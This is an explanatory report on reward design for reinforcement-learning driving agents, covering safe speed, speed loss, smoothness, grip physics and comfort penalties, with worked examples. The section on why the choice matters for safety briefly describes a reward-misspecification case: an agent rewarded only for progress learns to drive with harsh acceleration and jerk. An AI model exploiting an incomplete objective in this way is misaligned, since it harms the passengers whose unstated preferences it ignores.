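# Safe speed, low speed loss and smooth paths in automated driving: reward design versus learning from exploration

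## Background: what drivers leave unsaid and how a learning agent is given a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that lead to higher scores. This is attractive for driving because the program can improve with practice instead of following rules that engineers wrote in advance. But someone still has to decide what earns a high score, and people leave much of what they expect from a driver unsaid.

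A passenger who takes a taxi to the station gives the driver a destination and perhaps mentions a train. She doesn't say how fast to take the roundabout, when to start braking for a red light, or how steadily to hold the wheel, but she would complain if the driver got any of these wrong. A human driver knows these things from years of driving and of riding with other people. Driverless taxis do not always manage as well. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have had sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. A ride can also be unpleasant even when it is safe. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a passenger whose driver brakes later than she would have, so that for a moment she cannot tell whether the driver has noticed the need to slow down.

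An implicit objective is a quality of driving that people expect but seldom state as a number. Three such objectives concern how the vehicle moves: a safe speed, low speed loss and a smooth path.

### Measuring the three objectives

A safe speed is one at which the vehicle can hold its line through the bend ahead and stop for anything that may be standing beyond it. It depends on the grip, the road and the vehicle. In a bend, engineers usually look at lateral acceleration, which a passenger feels as a push towards the door. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the car's speed multiplied by its yaw rate, the rate at which its heading turns. A car doing 10 metres per second (36 km/h) while its heading turns by 0.2 radians per second has a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². At 14 metres per second on the same bend, the heading also turns faster, so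 lateral acceleration nearly doubles, to 3.9 m/s². Longitudinal acceleration is the change in speed over a time step divided by the length of the step, and it is negative under braking. These two figures are not enough to judge whether a speed is safe, because a child may run out between parked cars on a straight street, where lateral acceleration is zero at any speed.

Speed loss is speed that a driver gives up in a bend or manoeuvre beyond what grip and safety require. It is most naturally measured in time. If a car could safely take a bend 100 metres long at 10 metres per second but takes it at 8, it needs 12.5 seconds instead of 10 and loses 2.5 seconds, plus any time lost getting back up to speed. Calculating this loss requires knowing the highest safe speed for that bend on that day, which usually nobody knows. Racing avoids this problem because two lap times on the same track can be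 compared even if no one knows the ideal lap time.

A smooth path has no abrupt changes in steering, throttle or braking. The usual measure is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. If a car goes from coasting to braking at 2 m/s² within a tenth of a second, its jerk is 20 m/s³. When the same change takes a full second, the jerk falls to 2 m/s³, though the car ends up braking just as hard.

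Higher jerk does not always mean more discomfort. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, put 23 people in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and had them rate 136 short pulses of motion. Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, by an amount that depended on the direction, but pulses with higher jerk, which were also shorter, were rated more comfortable. This is evidence against treating jerk as a direct measure of how people feel, though it has little bearing on emergency braking because the pulses never exceeded 2 m/s². Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, also found that direction mattered. In their simulator experiment, 24 people rated three automated driving styles over 24 sections of a British road, and sideways and turning motion affected comfort more clearly than speeding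 up and slowing down. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no established comfort standard that a designer could use in a reward.

### How the agent receives a goal

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) gives the standard account, mainly in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which for a car might include its speed, heading, steering angle and the positions of nearby vehicles. The agent selects an action, and one step later it receives a new state and a single number, the reward. The policy is the learned rule that turns states into actions. For example, the agents that Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained choose one of 91 actions ten times a second, each combining one of seven accelerations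 with one of thirteen steering commands.

In this scheme, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even the car's own tyres and brakes. The agent picks a steering command, and the road's grip determines how the car responds. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions begin at the pedals and wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle movements, or the decision where to go. They give no single answer, but the level matters here because an agent that only picks routes cannot learn anything about cornering.

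The reward function is the rule that produces the number at each step. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* gives a compact example from 2021, for a car with a top speed of 6 metres per second. The car loses no points at top speed, 4 points per step when standing still, and an amount on a sliding scale in between. It also loses 0.1 points for each deceleration and 4 for each lane change. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed at impact, so a crash at full speed loses 36,500 points. These figures reflect judgments about driving, such as that a lane change is exactly as bad as one step spent motionless.

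The agent's task is to accumulate reward over the whole drive, not to collect the most at the next step. The return is the sum of rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a smaller value gives more weight to immediate rewards. A value near 1 makes the agent take long-term rewards into account.

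An invented example shows the arithmetic. It has four steps of five seconds each, far longer than the steps in a real system. A car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a bend that is safe at 10. The reward function gives one point per 50 metres of progress and subtracts 20 points if the car leaves the road, which also ends the drive. With γ = 0.9, four ways of driving score as follows.

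| Drive | Rewards at steps 1 to 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Slows steadily to 10 m/s, then speeds up again | 1.5, 1, 1, 1.5 | 4.30 |
| Slows to 5 m/s and crawls round | 1.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.47 |
| Does not slow, leaves the road at step 2 | 2, −20, 0, 0 | −16.00 |
| Covers the same ground as the first car, but pumps the pedals throughout | 1.5, 1, 1, 1.5 | 4.30 |

The first return is easiest to calculate backwards from the last reward, which is 1.5. One step earlier the return is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, before that it is 1 + 0.9 × 2.35 = 3.115, and at the start it is 1.5 + 0.9 × 3.115, or about 4.30. The result depends on γ. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and the car that leaves the road has the higher return, 2 compared with 1.5.

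This reward function has no term for braking, a safe speed or speed loss, but a car earns the best return by slowing down only as much as it needs to. The agent has to discover this through exploration, by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important features of reinforcement learning. Braking for a bend involves both, since it loses progress now and improves the return only later. They also describe a resulting dilemma, in which the agent must repeat actions that have worked to collect reward, but must try others to discover better ones. On a real road some of those trials would run the car off the road, so most of this learning happens in simulation, which also allows far more driving time. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained their agents for two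 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or more than six years of driving.

In the last row of the table, the passenger has had a very uncomfortable ride, yet the return is the same as for the steady car. However often the agent tried both driving styles, the rewards would not lead it to prefer either.

### Instrumental objectives and final preferences

An instrumental objective is worth meeting because it serves another one. For example, the car slows for the bend in order to stay on the road and keep making progress. Such objectives are common in everyday life. Sutton and Barto describe a man called Phil, who walks to the cupboard to get his breakfast cereal and grasps a spoon to eat it with. Nobody needs to reward him separately for grasping the spoon, because he already does it in order to eat. A final preference is something people want for its own sake, such as a ride that does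 not make them sick.

Smoothness can be a means to another goal or a goal in itself. In Learn-to-Race, a benchmark for agents that drive a simulated racing car, it is a means. According to the benchmark's *Task Overview*, strong agents should keep the curvature of their path low to maintain a high speed, for example by cutting corners. The benchmark divides the curvature of the track's centre line by that of the car's path, and a good racer should score at least 1. It also measures smoothness using jerk, because a good racer anticipates changes of speed and violent braking is dangerous. Both measures serve fast and safe laps, so a racing driver would take a rougher line if it were quicker and no riskier. The taxi passenger would not want the rougher line even if it saved her half a minute, or would at least want something in exchange.

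A rough test, then, is whether people would still want the quality if it stopped helping with anything else. Often the answer is partly yes. Early, gentle braking for a red light lowers the risk of a collision, but it is also easier on the passenger's neck. An agent rewarded only for avoiding collisions will brake gently only to the extent that doing so prevents them.

Sutton and Barto draw the same distinction when they advise that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose. Yet a few pages earlier they suggest giving a robot arm a small penalty for jerky motion, on top of a point for each object it puts in place. The two passages are compatible if smooth motion is itself one of the designer's goals. If smoothness were only a means of moving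 more objects, the penalty would not belong in the reward by their rule.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues measured how far success at the driving task can diverge from smoothness. They trained agents on traffic scenes from real roads with simple reward terms such as collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. With no limits on how abruptly they could move, the agents reached 98.7% of their goals and collided in about 0.5% of cases. They also exceeded a comfort limit drawn from the extremes of human driving on far more than a quarter of their steps, mostly through lateral jerk. When the researchers restricted the available actions to those within that limit, the best version reached 96.9% of goals and collided in 1.65% of cases. Under a stricter limit for normal driving, it reached 92.7% of goals. Learning to succeed at the task therefore did not make the agents drive smoothly, and enforcing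 smoothness made them somewhat less successful. The simulator probably exaggerates this gap because its vehicle model ignores tyre slip, so steering abruptly never reduces the car's grip, as it would on a wet road. In a more faithful model, some smoothness would help the agent complete the task, but the model would still leave out passenger discomfort.

### Three views, and why the choice matters for safety

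Researchers disagree about how a driving agent should acquire its implicit objectives. Some think designers should add them to the reward function as weighted terms. Others think designers should reward only outcomes, such as progress and the absence of collisions, and let the agent learn through exploration how to drive to achieve them. A third group thinks the agent should learn the objectives from people, through examples of their driving or their judgments of rides.

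The choice bears on safety because omitting an attribute from a reward function amounts to indifference towards it, as Knox and colleagues point out, following earlier work on AI safety by Amodei and others. In their example, an agent rewarded for progress without regard to the passenger's experience may learn to drive with high acceleration and jerk. Giving jerk no weight is more serious than giving it a low weight, because any amount of jerk is then acceptable for the smallest gain in an attribute that does carry weight.

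Harsh motion can also injure people without a collision. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, summarises a review of US workplace-safety data by the news site TechCrunch, which found whiplash and sprains among test drivers for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. Transdev, which employs testers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, most of them from aggressive braking, and one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few relative to the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Mogg does not trace these injuries to a reward function, and in at least two cases the software may have reacted to an obstacle that was not there. But a reward that counts only collisions and progress would have penalised these events only for the seconds lost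 while the car stood still.

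## Why the right speed and path depend on the vehicle and the road

The simplest way to tell a driving agent how fast to take bends is to give it a target speed, such as 50 km/h. Whether that speed suits a bend depends on the grip, the car's path and the road before and after the bend. Elementary physics shows how much the right speed can vary for a single bend.

The bend turns through 90 degrees, and its centre line has a radius of 20 metres. The middle of the car can use a strip 6 metres wide, 3 metres on each side of the centre line. The road must be wider than this to keep the car's sides on it. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts half the vehicle's width from each side of the track when computing a path. By that rule, a car 2 metres wide needs 8 metres of road here.

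### The grip limit

A car on a circular path of radius R at speed v accelerates towards the centre of the circle by v²/R. The tyres have to provide the force for this, which is the car's mass m times that acceleration. On a flat road they can provide at most about μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. At the limit the two are equal:

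mv²/R = μmg, so v = √(μgR)

*Minimum-lap-time optimization and simulation* (Massaro and Limebeer, 2021) gives this balance for a car without aerodynamic forces. With μ = 0.9, plausible for dry asphalt, a car on the centre line can travel at 13.3 metres per second, about 48 km/h. With μ = 0.5, as on a wet road, the limit falls to about 36 km/h.

Written without the radius, the same limit is that speed times yaw rate cannot exceed μg. Leng and colleagues use this form to define a stability limit and penalise their agent for exceeding it. The car then does not need to measure the bend's radius, but it still needs a value for μ, which is hard to know before the tyres reach the surface.

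### A wider path through the same bend

The car does not have to follow the centre line. It can start at the outer edge of the strip, touch the inner edge halfway round and run back out to the outer edge. The radius r of the widest circular arc of this kind follows from the geometry. Call the bend's angle θ, the radius of the strip's inner edge R_inner (17 metres) and the strip's width w. For the arc to join the outer edge smoothly on both straights, its centre must lie behind the centre of the bend by (r − R_inner − w)/cos(θ/2). The arc's midpoint is then at a distance of r minus that amount from the centre of the bend. For the arc to touch the inner edge, this distance must equal R_inner:

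r − (r − R_inner − w)/cos(θ/2) = R_inner

Solving for r gives

r = R_inner + w/(1 − cos(θ/2))

Here that is 17 + 6/(1 − 0.707), or about 37.5 metres. The arc begins 14.5 metres before the bend and ends 14.5 metres after it, so the car uses part of both straights. The table compares three paths between those two points.

| Path | Radius in the bend | Length | Limit at μ = 0.9 | Limit at μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
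| Inner edge | 17 m | 55.7 m | 44 km/h | 33 km/h |
| Centre line | 20 m | 60.4 m | 48 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Widest arc | 37.5 m | 58.9 m | 65 km/h | 49 km/h |

At 50 km/h on the dry centre line, the car would need a lateral acceleration of 9.6 m/s², but the tyres can supply only 8.8, so it slides wide. On the widest arc in the dry, 50 km/h is 15 km/h below the limit, and the car takes 4.2 seconds to get through the bend instead of 3.2. In the wet, 50 km/h is slightly too fast even on the widest arc. A reward for staying close to 50 km/h would therefore encourage the car to slide on the dry centre line and to drive needlessly slowly on the widest arc when it is dry.

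A racing driver can use the whole width of the track, but on an ordinary road most of that width belongs to oncoming traffic. A car 2 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has only 1.5 metres of room to move sideways. If the middle of the lane has a radius of 20 metres, the widest arc the car can follow has a radius of 24.4 metres. On a dry road, the car can take that arc at up to about 53 km/h, which is about 5 km/h faster than it could follow the middle of the lane. A sensible driver would stay well below that speed anyway, since she may have to stop for something hidden round the bend.

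### A bend that is still ahead

On a flat, dry road, the tyres can slow the car by at most μg, or 8.8 m/s². Slowing from speed v₀ to the bend's limit v takes a distance of (v₀² − v²)/(2μg). Since v² is μgR, this simplifies to

d = v₀²/(2μg) − R/2

A car that approaches the bend at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and will follow the centre line through it must start braking 25 metres before the bend in the dry and 54 metres before it in the wet. The right speed on the straight therefore depends on the bend ahead. Twenty metres before the bend, the car can still slow down in time from at most 83 km/h in the dry and 62 km/h in the wet.

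Engineers computed speed profiles of this kind for Formula One cars as early as the late 1950s, according to Massaro and Limebeer. Kapania, Subosits and Gerdes (2019), in *A Sequential Two-Step Algorithm for Fast Generation of Vehicle Racing Trajectories*, use three passes. The first uses the curvature of the path to calculate the highest speed that grip allows at each point. The second works forwards, lowering the speed wherever the engine could not have reached it. The third works backwards from each bend, lowering the speed wherever the brakes could not have slowed the car in time. This gives the fastest speed profile for that path, given the friction, engine and brakes.

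Braking and turning use the same grip. Kapania and colleagues express this with the friction circle, in which the square of a tyre's braking or driving force plus the square of its sideways force cannot exceed the square of μ times the load on the tyre. On the widest arc of a dry road at 50 km/h, turning uses 58% of the grip and leaves 81% for braking. The shares add up to more than 100% because the forces act at right angles. At 65 km/h, turning uses all the grip, and a driver who brakes will run wide.

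This makes late braking hard to correct. Suppose the car approaching the dry centre line at 25 metres per second starts to brake 5 metres, or a fifth of a second, too late. It enters the bend at 59 km/h instead of 48. Even if it uses all its grip to turn, it can follow a circle no tighter than 30 metres in radius. It leaves the 6-metre strip about 20 metres into the bend, 1.2 seconds after entering the bend and 2.4 seconds after it should have started braking. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same delay between the error and its effect in motor racing, where a slightly excessive entry speed may not put the car out of position on the track until several seconds later.

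An agent that acts ten times a second takes 24 steps in 2.4 seconds. The actions closest to the penalty are those just before the car leaves the strip, when the agent may be steering as well as anyone could. Discounting further weakens the link between the mistake and the penalty. A penalty of 20 points that arrives 24 steps after the mistake counts for only 1.6 points at the moment of the mistake if γ = 0.9, compared with 15.7 if γ = 0.99.

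*High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan, 2023) found that agents could do well until they had to plan their speed. The agents drove simulated one-tenth-scale racing cars and were rewarded for speed along the centre line and penalised for straying from it. On one track, agents with a top speed of 4 metres per second completed every lap. With a top speed of 6 metres per second they completed half, and at 8 they completed none. With a friction coefficient of 1, a car at 4 metres per second can follow a circle of radius 1.6 metres, but at 8 metres per second it needs a radius of 6.5 metres, so a slow car can take many bends without braking. When the reward instead compared their actions with those of a conventional planner, agents learned to slow for corners and completed 40% of laps with a top speed of 8 metres per second.

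### Least curvature and least time

Lap time is the sum, over every short piece of the path, of the piece's length divided by the speed there. A driver can reduce it with a shorter path or a higher speed, but these aims conflict. In the example bend, the path along the inner edge is 3.2 metres shorter than the widest arc, but its speed limit on a dry road is 21 km/h lower.

A minimum-curvature path keeps the bends as gentle as the track allows, regardless of length. The usual method minimises the sum of the squared curvatures along the path, where curvature is one divided by the radius. A minimum-time path, which is the true racing line, also has to account for length, engine, brakes and tyres. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing, notes that a minimum-curvature path needs fewer details about the vehicle and takes less time to compute. The survey also describes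 methods that look for the best compromise between the shortest and the least curved path, including one that uses an algorithm to search for the right weighting.

How much the two paths differ depends on the track. On an oval, where speed varies little, *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found only a slight difference. On a track with slow bends and long straights, the best path through a bend also depends on what follows it. A car using all its grip to turn has none left to accelerate, so a driver may turn more tightly in the first half of the bend to straighten up sooner. Massaro and Limebeer describe one method that plans 200 to 250 metres at a time and must weigh the time spent on each stretch against the speed at its end.

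Kapania and colleagues compared minimising curvature with minimising lap time directly, using a driverless Audi TTS on a 4.5-kilometre circuit in California. The car lapped in 138.6 seconds on their path, which they found by alternately minimising curvature and updating the speeds, and in 139.2 seconds on the path from the direct method. A professional driver's best lap was 137.7 seconds, though the researchers had planned both automated laps for slightly less grip than the road offered. The direct method had to build its path from a fixed number of curve segments and could settle on one that was only locally best, so its slower lap does not show that curvature is the better objective. The result does show that minimising curvature can come close, and it took far less computing time, with four or five rounds of 26 seconds each compared with several hours. The low-curvature path clearly lost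 time at a sharp right-hand bend on a steep downhill stretch. *Minimum curvature trajectory planning and control for an autonomous race car* (2020) reports that another real car lapped within a tenth of a second of a human driver's time at the 2018 Berlin Formula E event.

### Smooth paths with harsh controls

A car travels 100 metres along a straight road, from standstill to standstill, and can speed up or slow down by at most 5 m/s². The path has no curvature, so no path could be smoother. The quickest way to drive it is to accelerate at the limit for the first 50 metres and brake at the limit for the other 50, which takes 8.9 seconds. At the midpoint the acceleration jumps from +5 to −5 m/s². If the change takes a tenth of a second, the jerk is 100 m/s³. Varying the acceleration as a sine wave with the same peaks keeps jerk below 3 m/s³ but takes 11.2 seconds.

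Control theorists call the first pattern bang-bang control. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives it for a robot moving from rest to rest. *Semi-Analytical Minimum Time Solution for the Optimal Control of a Vehicle* (2016) proves that if only acceleration and braking have limits, the pattern holds on any smooth path and switches between them at most once. Massaro and Limebeer call such controls "endemic" in minimum-lap-time problems. These problems minimize only time, and the controls typically enter the equations linearly, so at almost every moment more throttle either helps or hurts, and the best setting is at one end of the range. Massaro and Limebeer also give an exception. When a powerful car reaches a speed limit on a long straight, it then needs only enough throttle to hold that speed.

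In bends, tyre grip often limits a vehicle before its engine or brakes do. Ben-Asher, Rimon and Ravina (2026), in *Minimum Time Trajectories for a Car-Like Mobile Robot Moving with Rigid Wheels*, calculated the quickest manoeuvres for a robot whose wheels must not slide. In a lane change at 5 metres per second, the front wheels were on the verge of sliding throughout. In a U-turn, the front wheels were on the verge of sliding for most of the manoeuvre, and the rear wheels were too for 0.4 seconds. During these phases, acceleration and steering were between their limits.

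Engineers who want gentler controls have to add a limit, filter or penalty to the problem. Many of the methods that Massaro and Limebeer review limit how fast the controls can change, or filter them to imitate the slower reactions of a human driver. Kapania and colleagues added a penalty for changes in steering angle to their curvature objective, because a real car had to follow the resulting path. Limiting tyre wear can have a similar effect. In one study in Massaro and Limebeer's review, the best way to control wear was to brake earlier and more smoothly into corners and use less throttle in fast ones. An agent that must make its tyres last therefore has an instrumental reason to drive somewhat smoothly.

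Penalising the controls does not necessarily produce a smooth path either. In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) penalised the size of the steering angle at each step, hoping the agent would find the path of least curvature. Instead, the agent stayed in the middle of the track and took the corners poorly. It lapped an empty track in 9.8 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for the best of the other rewards.

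The form of the penalty may explain part of this failure. For gentle steering, the steering angle is proportional to the path's curvature, and curvature added up over distance is the total change of heading. This is 90 degrees on both the centre line and the widest arc, so at the same speed the two paths incur about the same penalty. A car in the middle of the road would also have to steer outwards first to reach the start of the wide arc, which adds to the penalty. If the curvature were squared, the total would be lower on the widest arc, at 0.042 per metre compared with 0.079 per metre on the centre line.

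### What the agent must observe to learn smoothness

Suppose two cars pass the same point at 13 metres per second, and both brake at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The first was already braking at that rate, so its jerk is zero. The second was coasting, so its jerk is 20 m/s³. Both cars take the same action and have the same position and speed before and after it, so a reward function that uses only these quantities must give them the same reward.

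A designer can calculate jerk inside the simulator, where the full history is available, and subtract it from the reward. But if the agent cannot observe its recent acceleration or previous action, the same braking command in what looks like the same state will sometimes incur a penalty and sometimes not. The agent can then learn only the average penalty for braking, and may brake less often instead of more gradually.

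In principle, past positions would be enough, since two give a speed, three an acceleration and four a jerk. In their 2023 work, Evans and colleagues gave the agent two successive laser scans so that it could infer its speed. However, each further derivative magnifies measurement errors. If positions are a tenth of a second apart and each has an independent error of about a centimetre, the typical error in the calculated jerk is 45 m/s³, more than twice the jerk of the car that brakes suddenly.

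Giving the agent its acceleration, or the controls it last applied, is more practical. The racing agent that Ju and colleagues trained receives both. It observes its longitudinal and lateral acceleration. It also observes the current positions of the pedals and steering wheel, because its actions are changes to those positions. Such an agent can at least distinguish a sudden movement from the continuation of an earlier one.

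### Load, tyres, vehicle length and road surface

A full van cannot take a bend as fast as an empty one, because a tyre's grip increases less than in proportion to the load on it. The grip formula, in which mass cancels out, omits this effect. *A Computationally Efficient Framework for Free-trajectory Minimum-lap-time Optimization of Racing Cars* (2025) accounts for it with grip coefficients that depend on load, and also includes the shift of load between the left and right wheels in bends. A heavier vehicle also accelerates more slowly with the same engine. Massaro and Limebeer report that in simulations of a Formula One car, each extra kilogram added 0.036 to 0.037 seconds per lap, or about 3.6 seconds for 100 kilograms.

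The height of the load also matters. In the model of Ben-Asher and colleagues, braking shifts weight from the rear wheels to the front in proportion to the height of the centre of mass divided by the distance between the axles. For a car with a centre of mass 0.55 metres up and axles 2.7 metres apart, hard braking in the dry reduces the weight on the rear wheels by 37%. A roof box makes this reduction larger. A van with a tall load may tip over before it slides, in which case the grip formula gives too high a speed.

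Tyre grip changes during a single drive. Massaro and Limebeer describe simulations on the Barcelona circuit in which the first lap on new tyres was slow, partly because the tyres were cold. Several good laps followed before wear slowed the car again. A fixed value of μ would be too high at the start and the end.

A longer vehicle needs more steering for the same bend. Ben-Asher and colleagues give a vehicle's yaw rate as its front-wheel speed times the sine of the steering angle, divided by the distance between the axles. For the front wheels to follow a curve of 20-metre radius, a car with axles 2.7 metres apart needs a steering angle of 8 degrees, and a bus with axles 6 metres apart needs 17. The rear wheels run inside the path of the front wheels, by 0.2 metres for the car and 0.9 for the bus, so the bus cannot use the whole strip of road that is open to the car.

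In practice, a change in friction changes the quickest path as well as the speeds, because the car has other limits, such as engine power or a fixed entry speed. Only the speeds would change if friction changed by the same factor everywhere and nothing else limited the car. When Ben-Asher and colleagues doubled the friction coefficient μ from 1 to 2 in their U-turn, with entry and exit speeds fixed at 10 metres per second, the time fell from 3.1 to 2.0 seconds and the best path became tighter. Grip can also vary along the road. Christ, Wischnewski and colleagues planned racing lines with local differences in friction in *Time-optimal trajectory planning for a race car considering variable tyre-road friction coefficients*. Massaro and Limebeer report that differences of 0.1 either way moved the best path by up to 2.9 metres.

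Simple vehicle models leave out much of this. *From the racetrack to the road* cites a finding that the widely used kinematic model, which assumes the wheels roll without slipping, is invalid when a manoeuvre needs more than half the available friction. The car taking the widest arc at 50 km/h in the dry already exceeds that threshold, so an agent trained in a simulator without a friction limit could not learn the right speed for this bend.

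The slope of the road across its width also changes the limit. If b is that slope, counted as positive when the road slopes down towards the inside of the bend, the formula becomes v = √(gR(μ + b)/(1 − μb)). A 5% slope raises the dry limit on the centre line from 48 to 50 km/h if it faces inwards and lowers it to 45 km/h if it faces outwards. At the target of 50 km/h, the car would be just within the limit on the inward slope but would leave its line on the outward slope.

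## The case for writing speed and smoothness into the reward

A fixed target of 50 km/h is a poor rule for bends, but designers can write better ones. They can penalise acceleration instead of speed, or compare the car's path with a precomputed line. Writing such terms is not easy. The main argument for doing so is that people can read a term, work out what driving it favours, object to it and change it before any car has moved.

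### Checking a reward on paper

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) designed a reward for a simulated car at junctions without traffic lights. They scaled each part to a range of one point and weighted it by priority. Progress has a weight of 1, driving style (speed and position in the lane) 1/4, and comfort 1/16. The penalty for a collision is 25 to 50 points, depending on the speed of impact. The comfort penalty can never exceed 1/16 of a point per step, so it would take 400 steps of the worst possible discomfort to equal the penalty for the mildest collision. An agent that has learned this reward well has no reason to hit something to avoid a hard stop.

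The same arithmetic reveals a weakness in the reward. A stationary car loses 0.125 points per step for missing the target speed of 4 metres per second. Without discounting, a car that waits 200 steps behind an obstacle loses as many points as it would in the mildest collision, although the researchers set out to stop agents from crashing to avoid a long wait. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, even an endless wait loses only 12.5 points, so the car should wait, but with a γ of 0.999 it loses 125. A reader can find this problem by hand in a few minutes, which would be impossible if a neural network produced the reward. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) make this argument for rewards written as readable code, especially where safety is at stake.

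Designers can also base a written term on a legal limit. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, limits lane-keeping systems in passenger cars to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and a lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, of 5 m/s³. The car therefore needs at least 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, treats a demand for braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. These rules cover only particular systems, but they give designers limits they can justify. In the 20-metre bend of the earlier examples, 3 m/s² corresponds to 28 km/h, far below the 48 km/h that a dry road allows. Grip becomes the tighter limit only when μ falls below about 0.3, as on snow.

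### The usual terms

The simplest speed term penalises the relative difference from a target:

−|v − v_target| / v_target

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that designers often set the target speed to the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather. The reviewers would prefer a target calculated from all the relevant conditions, but expect this to be hard on real roads.

A comfort term usually combines several measures of motion. The 2025 junction reward uses

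−⅓ × (|a|/a_max + |steering rate|/maximum steering rate + |j|/j_max)

where a is acceleration, j is jerk and a_max is 8 m/s². The maximum jerk, j_max, is a_max divided by the length of a time step. Because 8 m/s² is close to the limit of grip on a dry road, ordinary discomfort costs very little. After weighting, steady braking at 2 m/s² costs 0.005 points per step. The car earns as much in progress reward by going 0.03 metres per second faster. Few passengers would accept that exchange, but at least they can see it and argue for another weight.

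A less obvious flaw is that a penalty proportional to jerk does not favour braking gradually. Reaching the same deceleration in a tenth of a second instead of a full second makes the jerk ten times as high, but it lasts only a tenth as long, so the total penalty is the same. The penalty does discourage pumping the pedals, since every reversal adds to the total. Squaring the jerk solves the problem, because the total penalty for the sudden start is then ten times as large as for the gradual one.

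Other designers penalise changes in the agent's commands instead of the car's motion. GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level agent for the Gran Turismo racing games, was built to win races, but its reward still included smoothness terms. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), one term penalises the size of each change in steering angle, and another penalises frequent changes of steering direction.

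A reference-line term rewards the car for staying close to a chosen path. Leng and colleagues use 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance from the line in metres. A car on the line earns 1 point per step before weighting, a car one metre away earns 0.5, and a car three metres away earns 0.1.

Designers can also write part of what makes a speed safe into the reward. The junction reward penalises a car for coming closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance, on the pessimistic assumption that it first accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². This distance is 5.7 metres at 4 metres per second and 9.7 metres at 6 metres per second, so the penalty starts before a collision, and farther from the obstacle at higher speeds.

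Abouelazm and colleagues tested what these terms add. In their lighter traffic setting, an agent with rewards only for progress, traffic rules and the end of the drive reached its goal in 34% of drives and collided in 43%. With style and comfort terms added, it reached the goal in 64% and collided in 36%. With a risk term as well, it reached the goal in 73% and collided in 20%. The style terms also cut the share of drives that ended off the road from 23% to 0.2%, though this rose to 7% with the risk term. The added terms therefore improved outcomes that the simplest reward already covered, perhaps because they give the agent more frequent guidance and so help it learn faster. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so the experiment does not show whether the simplest reward would have caught up with more training. The researchers also did not report whether the comfort term made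 the ride more comfortable.

### A speed that adapts to the bend

A well-chosen term can give a different speed for every bend without a list of target speeds. Suppose each second of driving costs c points, and lateral acceleration a costs a further wa² points per second. A car that takes a bend of radius R at speed v spends 1/v seconds on each metre, and its lateral acceleration is v²/R. The cost per metre is therefore

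(c + wa²)/v = c/v + wv³/R²

Going faster reduces the time cost but increases the comfort cost. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to v is zero:

−c/v² + 3wv²/R² = 0, so v⁴/R² = c/(3w)

Since v²/R is the lateral acceleration, this means

a = √(c/(3w))

The agent does best by taking every bend at the same lateral acceleration, whatever the radius, which means driving more slowly in tighter bends. A designer who wants 3 m/s², the limit in Regulation 79, can set c to 27 times w.

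On ordinary roads, however, drivers generally accept less lateral acceleration the faster they are going. A designer can allow for this by making the weight grow with the square of speed, w = kv². The comfort penalty per metre is then kv⁵/R², and the best lateral acceleration is √(c/(5k))/v, which halves when the speed doubles. The table compares both versions with a fixed target speed, using constants chosen so that all three agree in a bend of 80 metres.

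| Radius of bend | Fixed target speed | Constant weight | Weight growing with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h, 8.0 m/s² | 23 km/h, 2.0 m/s² | 29 km/h, 3.2 m/s² |
| 80 m | 46 km/h, 2.0 m/s² | 46 km/h, 2.0 m/s² | 46 km/h, 2.0 m/s² |
| 320 m | 46 km/h, 0.5 m/s² | 91 km/h, 2.0 m/s² | 72 km/h, 1.3 m/s² |

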